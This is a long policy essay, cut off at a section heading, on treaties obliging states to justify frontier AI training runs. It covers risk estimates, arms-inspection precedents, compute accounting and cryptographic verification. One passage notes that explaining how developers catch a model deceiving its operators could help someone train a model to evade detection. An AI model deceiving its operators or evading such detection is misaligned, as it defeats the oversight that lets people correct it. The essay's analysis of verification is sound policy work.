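Estimates of AI risk vary widely. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on how likely AI is to threaten human survival. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But the survey concerns AI in general, and the risk from one training run is presumably smaller and even harder to estimate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that experts could predict the likelihood of human extinction over, say, 25 years of unrestricted AI development. Their forecast might help, but there is no record of past extinctions to test it against.

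The formula also becomes less useful as H grows. If H is a million times B, an approving body should refuse any run with a risk above roughly one in a million, and no developer could show that its risk was lower. One way to limit this problem is Weeramantry's approach to radioactive waste, which would shift the burden only after someone had shown that the danger was at least "within the bounds of reasonable possibility". An AI treaty could hold objectors to the same test.

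### Refusal has victims too

Wrongly refusing a training run harms people, although they are hard to identify. If the assistant would have helped doctors diagnose patients earlier, some patients will be worse off without it. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that the benefits of AI are substantial and certain, while there is no consensus on the existential risk. He wants regulators to wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues base much of their case on the right to life, but they also report that UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right, so a government could appeal to the same right when defending a training run.

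The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the precautionary principle as paralysing, because it can forbid both regulation and inaction. In AI competition, for example, the United States might lose control of a model if it continues training, but if it stops, a rival might gain a lasting military advantage. Either outcome might be irreversible, so a government trying to avoid irreversible harm would still have to decide which to risk.

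Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thinks a large margin of safety makes sense for these, and he wants governments to get it by the cheapest effective means. Refusing the run may not be the cheapest. If p is 10%, B is 50 and H is 99, the expected loss is 9.9 from allowing the run and 45 from refusing it. If on-site inspectors and tighter security cost 2 and prevented 90% of the harm, the expected loss would be about 3. A state that failed to justify its run might therefore have to accept conditions instead of stopping.

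### Leaders and followers

States may disagree about B even if they agree about the risk. A government has little reason to count a rival's lost ground as a harm, so it might set B at 1 for the rival's run and refuse the run at any risk above 1%. For its own run, it would count the lost ground, set B at 50 and accept any risk up to 34%. If both runs carried a 10% risk, each government would allow its own and refuse the other's.

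Chinese officials and media have already expressed a similar suspicion. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In July 2026, Xi Jinping opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for both cooperation with China on the pace of AI development and continued limits on its chip purchases. The state-run Global Times called his remarks "packed with containment provisions", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

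The US government fears that it would lose its lead. The same report describes Donald Trump's claim that more regulation could let China overtake the United States in AI, and his repeated statement that the leading nation "wins". His adviser David Sacks said that the US could neither trust China nor verify its commitments, and should not "hand the whole ball game to China". Sacks worries partly that a rival would cheat, but an honest rival could also gain if an approving body delayed American training runs.

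The objection from states that are behind has some merit. If the duty covered only new runs, the leader could keep using its existing models while a follower had to justify a run just to catch up. The leader would probably also have more experts to write justifications and find faults in other states' justifications. Druzin and colleagues mention the related concern that precautionary rules can conceal protectionism. But the leader usually plans the largest runs, so it would have to disclose more and would lose more from a refusal.

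A treaty could reduce the unfairness by applying the duty to the largest runs first, wherever they take place, and by requiring a justification before a leader trains an existing model further. The leader would then have to meet the standard before enforcing it on others. Yuyuan Tantian asked for something similar in a post quoted by the Associated Press, writing that substantive talks can begin only after the United States shows that safety rules are equally effective for its own companies. American companies would carry most of the burden at first, and Washington would be unlikely to agree unless China's largest runs came under the same rule from the start.

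## Can a state prove that a run serves no prohibited purpose?

A government that has to justify a training run may have to prove a negative. It can show that an assistant trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will answer patients' questions, but even strong evidence of that use would not assure a rival that the model isn't also meant for breaking into power grids.

A customs officer can prove that a suitcase contains no bomb by emptying it, because the suitcase is small and the officer knows what a bomb looks like. Proving a negative is hard when there are too many places to look, or when nobody could recognise the forbidden thing by sight. The rival's suspicion raises both difficulties, because it covers the aim of this run, the possible uses of the finished model, and the existence of other runs.

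### Aims, uses and other runs

If a government claims that a training run has no prohibited aim, inspectors cannot observe whether this is true, because an aim is a state of mind. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, leaves out agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because nobody could find evidence of whether a state was complying. The paper says that a declaration of intent can help to build norms, but does not count it as a claim that others can verify.

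It is also unclear whose purpose matters. A company's engineers may be building a general assistant while an intelligence service, without telling them, plans to adapt it for a prohibited purpose. Because the state is accountable for the run, its government would have to vouch for every ministry that might have plans for the model.

Testers can examine a claim that nobody could put the finished model to a forbidden use, because the claim is about the model itself. Harack and colleagues point out, however, that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it but has much more trouble proving it lacks one. If testers fail to get the model to break into a practice network, a more skilled team might still succeed. The claim will also often be false for a general model, because its skills serve attackers as well as honest customers, so requiring proof would amount to a ban.

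It is hard to prove that no other run exists because there are so many places to look. A company can open a data centre to inspectors and explain what every team there is doing, but this doesn't show that no team is at work somewhere else. A rival state needs an answer on this point too, because complete documentation of a hospital assistant doesn't rule out a second model being trained at a hidden site.

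### Iraq and South Africa

Arms inspectors have dealt with similar claims. Iraq and South Africa both said they no longer had certain weapons, but only South Africa convinced other governments.

Iraq had little choice about inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Kelley (2023), who worked as a nuclear inspector in Iraq, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the country's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned only activities the IAEA already knew about. Inspectors soon found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material.

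In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a last opportunity, under which it had to declare all its weapons programmes and then either hand over what was left or supply evidence that nothing was left. This came close to requiring Iraq to prove a negative. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that most of the pages reprinted earlier documents and that the declaration did not seem to contain new evidence on the open questions.

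Some of these questions were about quantities of weapons. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the figure at 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which Blix treated as unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of this.

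Iraqi officials argued that they should have the benefit of the doubt if nobody had evidence against them. Blix replied that he presumed nothing about whether Iraq had forbidden weapons, and that presumptions would not solve the problem. Iraq had let his inspectors into every site they asked to see, so access was not the main difficulty. On 7 March 2003 he reported that Iraq had been taking more initiatives since the end of January (United Nations, 2003). The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

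The Iraq Survey Group, a large American intelligence effort, then searched the country. Kelley writes that it confirmed almost all of the nuclear inspectors' findings, including that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind in 2002–2003. The group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old munitions from before 1991. The bombs had apparently seemed to be missing only because the paperwork was incomplete.

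South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and made the core of a seventh. By September 1991 it had taken them apart and melted down the uranium. In March 1993 its president announced what it had done, and the government invited the IAEA to check, although no treaty obliged it to open its former weapons programme.

The evidence was far from complete. Officials had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, and the records of the weapons' dismantling were brief handwritten lists.

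But South Africa still had the highly enriched uranium, the material that makes such a bomb possible. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors worked out how much there should be. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a part richer in the isotope uranium-235 and a part poorer in it, so the total uranium-235 that comes out should match the amount that went in. At first the figures for the pilot plant did not match. The inspectors went through many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut down, until the gap was no larger than the normal uncertainty in such data. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

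Even then, the IAEA concluded only that its team had found "no indication" that any usable sensitive components remained, not that it had proved there were none. Kelley notes that the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that South Africa's nuclear material was all in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. A body with thirty days to decide on a training run could not wait for that kind of assurance.

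### What made the difference

Kelley stresses that South Africa wanted the inspectors there and helped them. This cooperation explains a good deal, but he also describes the Iraqis as highly cooperative in 2002 and 2003. After Iraq's years of concealment, other governments had some reason to treat each gap in its records as another lie, while they judged gaps in South Africa's records more generously.

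The type of evidence mattered as well. Inspectors could measure South Africa's uranium and compare it with what the plant could have made. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax without inspectors present, so even an honest official could not produce the anthrax to prove the claim.

The same contrast appears within Iraq. According to Kelley, the nuclear inspectors thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, while Blix still had a long list of open questions about chemical and biological weapons. Kelley helped lead the nuclear team, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but the later American search supports him. Both sets of inspectors dealt with the same government, but uranium is easier to account for than bacteria.

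Good evidence did not prevent the war, though. Kelley complains that the United States kept pressing the nuclear inspectors to say there were "unsettled issues", and that it chose minor ones that nobody was likely ever to resolve. There were also reports of uranium buried in graveyards and of weapons factories under Saddam Hussein's palaces. A rival that does not want to be convinced can always make another allegation. An AI agreement would therefore need a fixed list of questions for the training state to answer, and a rule that an adequate answer closes a question unless new evidence appears.

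The agreement would also have to make developers keep records from the first day of training. If a developer deleted its logs, its government would, like Iraq, be unable to prove its compliance, even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

### Replacing the negative with things to check

Harack and colleagues describe how verification usually deals with negative claims. Inspectors start from what a state has declared, because a declaration makes a limited number of definite claims. They look for omissions and inconsistencies. They also count a resource that the forbidden activity would need and that exists in a known, limited quantity. In South Africa they counted enriched uranium, and for AI they could count the computation that chips perform.

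For the assistant, the government could declare the training code, the training data, the results of tests on the model, and the number of hours each chip worked. These are positive claims, and an inspector can catch a state in a false one. (Whether a developer could show all this to foreigners without losing valuable secrets is a separate problem.)

A run's code and data are the best evidence of its aim. A treaty could prohibit specific things that a run with a forbidden aim would probably involve, such as training exercises in breaking into other states' networks or a contract with a military cyber unit. Inspectors could search the data for such exercises and repeat part of the training to confirm that the developer used the code and data it declared. If they found no such exercises and the repeated training matched, they could conclude that the run was consistent with its declared purpose,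 but they could not rule out a plan that left no trace in the files. The IAEA reached this kind of conclusion about South Africa.

Employees may know about such a plan. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and could help verify a wide range of claims. But they depend on people being free to talk. When Blix asked to interview eleven Iraqis, all of them insisted on speaking at the government's monitoring office or with an official present. Iraq also gave him the names of only about 400 people from its old chemical, biological and missile programmes, although earlier inspectors had known of more than 3,500.

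Since tests cannot rule out misuse, it would be more realistic to ask who can use the model and under what controls. Kelley points out that South Africa was able to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium, which it has used to produce medical isotopes. It had to keep the uranium where the IAEA could check on it, but did not have to prove that the uranium could never go into a bomb.

A model is harder to guard in this way, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Inspectors would also need to be sure that the developer had given them the right model to test, not a weaker one.

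### Accounting for the chips

Records of chip-hours help establish whether another run exists. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it. The operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, which is slightly too small to train the assistant in 90 days. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a figure for 16 H100 chips that works out at 990 trillion operations per second for each, or roughly 10¹⁵. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the data centre could perform

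100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If inspectors can account for 99% of this work, about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unaccounted for. 1,000 of the chips could do that much in 90 days, or the whole data centre could do it in just under 22 hours. It is less than a hundredth of the computation used for the assistant, so the company could not have trained a second assistant on these chips without the inspectors noticing.

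Suppose that the agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The unexplained 1% is about three times this limit. The limit is only 0.32% of the total 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the work to leave less than 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained. They could overlook no more than seven hours of the data centre's time in three months.

Inspectors could reach this level by re-running only a sample of the work. They could divide the 216 million chip-hours into blocks of 1,000 and choose blocks at random. If 1% of the blocks are false, the probability that a sample of n blocks contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ, so a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.32% are false, the inspectors need about 930 blocks for the same chance, which is less than half a percent of the total. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false block. The inspectors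 would also need a data centre that both sides trusted, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists among the things that governments would have to start developing early.

A harder problem is that inspectors do not know exactly how efficiently the chips ran. A developer could complete all its declared training but claim that its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed when they ran at 41%. Over 90 days, the unreported percentage point amounts to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the limit. Re-running a block would confirm the declared result, but inspectors would also have to time it on the same equipment to check the declared speed. Breakdowns cause a similar problem, because a chip listed as broken in the register may have been doing other work.

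The 40% is an assumption. Epoch AI's estimates for the Grok 4 run imply roughly 57%, which would raise all the totals by about two-fifths. A cautious inspector would use the highest speed a cheating developer could plausibly achieve.

Inspectors also need to be more accurate as they monitor more chips over longer periods, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later.

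| Known chips | Period | Work they could do (FLOP) | Left over if inspectors account for 99% | Share to account for to leave less than 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | One year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 99.92% |
| 1,000,000 | One year | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 99.992% |

If 1% of the compute from a million chips were unexplained, it would be enough for a frontier training run. Compute accounting can therefore rule out a second very large run at one site fairly well, but it would need extraordinary precision to rule out small runs across a whole country.

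### Secret chips

The calculations so far cover only chips that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues warn that accounts based on these chips would be misleading if a state produced others in secret. They suggest that inspectors could still roughly estimate secret production, because a country that puts more money and skilled people into known chip production has less of both to use in secret.

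MIRI has proposed an agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It studied how a state could evade this rule by scattering its chips across clusters just below the limit and linking them over the internet to train one model. MIRI now wants states to also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many clusters. The state would need tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit each one, so someone would probably reveal the run or leave evidence of it.

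This is plausible, although MIRI is defending its own proposal and its estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates to larger scales than anyone has tried. The argument also concerns very large runs. At 40% of rated speed, about 320 secret chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and about 80 could do it in a year. Those 80 chips would fit into five clusters of 16, which a state might well manage to hide, although linking the clusters over the internet would slow them down somewhat.

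### Misclassified work

Known chips may also be used for something other than the purpose recorded in the register. A developer might record that 10,000 chips were used to answer customers' questions when they were really used to train a new model. Harack and colleagues note that it is very difficult to use data on hardware usage to tell types of work apart reliably, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Measuring power consumption probably would not settle the matter either, but inspectors would have a better chance with temporary access to the code.

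Another approach is to make the false entry less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still serve customers, because questions and answers are small amounts of text, but they could not contribute efficiently to a large training run, in which chips exchange much larger updates. A single group could still exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so this approach also works better against large runs than small ones.

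### Changes of purpose after training

Even perfect accounts only describe the past. Suppose the assistant's file is accurate and inspectors confirm all of it, but six months later the armed forces buy a copy of the assistant and train it further on methods for breaking into foreign networks. This might take a tiny fraction of the original computation, far too little for compute accounting to detect, and the original justification would still be true.

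An agreement could deal with this by making the duty continue after the training run. The state would have to report further training and new military customers, and the developer would have to keep the model in data centres that inspectors could monitor. South Africa accepted something similar. The IAEA kept checking machine tools and presses from the old weapons programme until 2004, by which time they had gone to other industries and were clearly not part of a new one.

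To monitor a model this way, inspectors must know where every copy is. If the developer publishes the model, anyone can download it and change its purpose, so the state could justify only the developer's intended use.

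## What secrets would a justification give away?

To convince a rival that training the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assistant is justified, a government would have to hand over much of what the company hides from its competitors. Secrecy is a difficulty even for the planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents, though an incident report would contain far less than a justification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo predicts that how long the channel lasts will depend on how sensitive information is protected.

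### What the file would contain

| Part of the file | What it would help to show | What others could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who wants the model and what for | A rival state learns which ministries want it; a competitor learns the product plan and the customers |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | That the declared computation fits the declared model | A competitor can copy design choices without repeating the failed experiments behind them |
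| Training data | That there are no exercises in attacking networks | A competitor learns which mixture of sources works; a thief gets private or licensed text |
| Training code | That the developer trained the model as it claims | A rival with enough chips can repeat the process |
| Evaluation results | What the model can do and whether its safeguards work | A rival learns the model's strengths; an attacker learns which safeguards fail |
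| Chip locations | That inspectors can find and count the chips | A saboteur or military planner gets a list of targets |
| Security measures | That the model is hard to steal | A thief learns which defences to prepare for |

Some of what a justification would reveal is less secret than companies suggest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. Satellites can also find the largest data centres. But a justification that discussed only general metrics would not convince a suspicious rival, who would want to see the data and code for the specific model.

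If the code contained a method that reduced the computation needed for training by a fifth, a competitor who learned it could save about $98 million on a run as expensive as Grok 4's. The finished model is worth even more than such a method. A model with a trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that make it up, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a portable drive. The justification would not need to include the weights, but anyone who tested the model would need some kind of access to them.

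Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists what checks should keep hidden: the weights, training and customer data, evaluation questions, and unrelated infrastructure details. The list is sensible, but it includes several of the things an inspector would most like to examine.

### When checking enough reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between detecting cheating and keeping the inspected state secure. A state will sign an agreement only if inspections are likely to catch a cheating rival, but the same inspections may show the inspecting state how to attack or overtake the state it inspects. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

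They set this out in a model in which one state could arm secretly and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for waiting, the watched state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the reward for complying, which the cheater loses once the other side finds out.

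Suppose G is 100, S is 20, k is 1 and a secret effort has a 10% chance of success. Inspectors then need at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, they need about a 94% chance. Now suppose any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The two states could agree on any chance of detection between 39% and 60% in the first case, but no level of inspection would satisfy both in the second.

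The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why fast progress in AI makes an agreement harder, because inspectors have to see more when a secret run could produce results sooner.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A technique that limits what else inspectors learn could therefore help as much as one that detects cheating better.

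Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods of history. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Iraq later obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow its government. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections they demand would give too much away.

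According to the same theory, the trade-off is worse when the restricted activity looks like ordinary civilian work and when other secrets are kept nearby. Frontier training looks like civilian work from outside, but a government can choose what else to keep near it. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit later without causing alarm.

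AI may also be a harder case than the model suggests. In the model, a state that regrets opening up can recover its security by shutting the inspectors out again. That works reasonably well for a military base, where the troops can move, but not for a training method, because the rival's engineers will still know it after the inspectors leave.

### Explaining safety can teach the method

An explanation of why a model is safe may itself be dangerous or valuable. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because the company removed certain research papers from the training data. An inspector would want to see the list of papers, but someone who wanted to make the weapon could use the same list as a reading guide. Similarly, a description of how the company catches a model that tries to deceive its operators could help someone train a model to avoid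 being caught.

Safety methods can also make models more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A rival that received a full explanation of such a method could use it to improve a military model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers, for each area of research separately, how far joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information.

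A state that explains its method would sometimes want others to copy it. If a rival is going to train a powerful model anyway, everyone is safer when the rival knows how to keep it under control. But a government that shares a method cannot ensure that it is used only for this purpose. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main limit on agreements to share AI knowledge, even with better technology for checking compliance.

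### Biological and chemical inspections

Governments once tried and failed to write inspection rules for a similar industry. In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the checks the treaty lacked. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their main biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and plants, and it provided for visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

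On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Drug companies had worried that visiting inspectors could learn how they grew their organisms, which is often as valuable as the finished product. The government also had biodefence work to protect. That September, journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercially available equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. Officials called the projects defensive, but under the protocol other states might have asked them to prove that they were.

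Mahley also said the protocol would not improve his government's ability to verify compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the US government thought the inspections would reveal too much about honest states and too little about cheats. Supporters of the protocol could fairly answer that American negotiators had helped to weaken the inspections. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

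The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the same conflict through managed access. A member that accuses another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The inspected state may protect information that has nothing to do with the accusation. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It can also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the state refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way.

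An AI agreement could borrow much of this. An inspector could search the assistant's training data for exercises in breaking into networks and receive only the answer "found" or "not found". The company could hide the names of other customers and let the inspector choose which racks of chips to open.

But the precedent is weaker than it looks. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have tested this most intrusive form of inspection only in exercises. Secrets are also easier to protect at a chemical plant, where an inspector can take a sample while a cloth covers the control panel. In AI, the evidence inspectors need may be the training code that the developer wants to keep secret, and an expert who reads it for an hour could remember the key idea.

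### Inspectors, proofs and machines

Technical responses to this problem try to replace the expert's reading with a calculation whose result both sides can trust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They recommend turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Judging by the names, oversight includes inspections and audits, proof includes cryptography, and infrastructure includes specially built chips or data centres. Most workable plans combine these approaches.

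Oversight is the most mature approach. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the US and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. International inspectors could also begin visiting data centres and counting chips without new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. But physical access exposes more secrets, because inspectors inside a data centre see more than they need to answer a single question. Harack and colleagues oppose relying on people alone, because doing so creates security problems and people may be unreliable.

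Proof-based methods start from a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. A developer can give inspectors the string today and show later that it has not altered the file. The technique is mature and widely used on the internet.

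Commitments make it possible to re-run part of a training run without showing it to the rival. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard, where neither can see the other's data. A check could work like this:

1. During training, the developer gives inspectors commitments to its code, its data and each saved copy of the half-trained model.
2. The inspectors choose a stretch of the run at random.
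3. The developer sends the files for that stretch, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there recalculate the strings, which shows whether the developer has swapped any files.
5. They repeat the stretch and compare the result with the developer's saved copy. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so both sides must agree beforehand how close the match has to be.
6. They run the inspectors' own secret tests on the files, report whether the files passed, and erase everything.

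The neutral data centre could be small. For a site with 100,000 chips, a sample of 930 blocks comes to about 930,000 chip-hours, which roughly 430 similar chips could re-run in 90 days.

Even this arrangement can leak secrets. A pass-or-fail answer reveals only one bit, so nobody could extract two terabytes of weights that way. But twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, which may be enough to identify a training method. The two sides would therefore have to agree on what the tests may cover, even if the exact questions stay secret.

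Evaluation inside protected hardware works in a similar way, but on a single chip or group of chips. Some AI chips have a trusted execution environment, which keeps data hidden from the computer's owner while the chip processes it. Both sides first approve the program that will run. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. The chip outputs only the scores and a signed statement of which program it ran. This hides the weights from the developer's rival and the questions from the developer, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The evaluator also has to compare the model's commitment with one from training or from the version in use, because otherwise the developer could submit a less dangerous model.

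This technique is partly ready. Lawfare, an online publication on national security, reports that OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an approach of this kind, and argues that developers could apply it at scale today. That may well be true between a company and a friendly regulator, but using it between rival states would be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. China would also have to trust chips designed in the United States, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

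They suggest putting simpler devices in the network cables instead, to make commitments to all the data that passes through. Engineers could build these devices, perhaps within months, using older manufacturing methods that both countries can inspect, but nobody yet knows how hard it would be to install them everywhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also aims to record a data centre's traffic without a processor that both sides must trust.

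The most ambitious technique is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. This is true of small calculations, but producing such a proof usually takes far more work than the calculation itself. If it took a thousand times as much, chips that finished a training run in 100 days would need about 274 years to prove it. For a frontier run, a state could at most prove a few narrow facts this way and would have to rely on re-running samples of the training for the rest.

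Infrastructure is the least mature of the three approaches at the scale a treaty would need. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks but caution that many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), legal and commercial barriers and concerns about sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

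### What none of them can hide

In principle, these techniques protect the architecture, data, code and evaluation questions fairly well, because a computer can test them and report only the result. They can partly protect locations. A chip could prove which region it is in, without giving an address, by measuring how long its signals take to reach known servers, but inspectors who count chips in person have to know where to go. Security measures are harder to protect, because whoever checks them for weaknesses will know about any they find.

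No technique can shield the purpose of a run in this way. A computer can confirm that a contract with a hospital is the same document that the developer committed to six months earlier, but not that the hospital really wants the model or that the intelligence service doesn't. A person has to read the plans, ask who is paying and judge whether the explanation is believable. If the purpose is to find flaws in the country's own power grid, the rival learns from an honest answer that the government is worried about its grid, even though the agreement permits the run.

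Nor can a government safely withhold the purpose only when it is sensitive. If it named the customer for every civilian run and refused for every military one, each refusal would announce a military customer. It would have to use the same sealed procedure for all its runs, including the harmless ones, and allow a few people to read what was inside. (Those readers might have employers or governments with an interest in the answer.)

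Delay helps protect most secrets other than a training run's purpose. A training method that is valuable in January may be common knowledge by the following year, so a developer might accept inspection of an old run but not a current one. Delay can't protect the purpose if training must be justified in advance, because the government has to explain its plans before the run begins, when they are most useful to a rival. It could protect them by describing the purpose in very general terms, but the justification would then contain little more than "a general assistant".

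## Would the duty reward states that declare falsely?

A government that doesn't want to explain a training run can lie about it. Suppose two rival states each plan a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One hands over its company's training plan and customer contracts, waits thirty days, answers objections and may have to cancel the run. The other is a closed state, where the press, courts and whistleblowers are unlikely to expose a false declaration. It files a plausible plan for a general assistant, invents some customers, and trains a model for breaking into power grids. The honest state has lost time, secrets and perhaps a product, while its rival has lost almost nothing and may have read the honest state's file.

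The objection rests on two assumptions: that a closed state would probably get away with the lie, and that telling the truth is expensive.

### Sacks on trust and verification

In September 2026, Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slower pace of AI development, according to the Associated Press. He also complained that year that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", which recalls Ronald Reagan's slogan from the 1980s missile negotiations, "trust, but verify". Sacks argued that AI differs in this respect from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union.

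Sacks was talking about promises to slow down, but his argument applies at least as well to a duty to justify, because a run's purpose is harder to check than its size.

Sacks had already explained in June why he thought delay was harmful. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On those figures, a thirty-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead if the company could do nothing useful while it waited and Chinese developers did not wait. Sacks was arguing against an American regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, so his worry about delay would remain even if China declared everything honestly, unless its developers had to wait too.

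Sacks accepts some agreements that he cannot verify. In May, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he thought talks with China on common interests were worthwhile, though he expected limited results. He cited one success, the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system, but neither has much to gain from cheating, since a computer error could start a war that both would lose. A state could gain much more by secretly training a frontier model.

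The claim "we can't verify" is roughly right about purpose today, but less convincing as a claim about the future. Harack and colleagues think that five years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable.

### The Soviet Union and Syria

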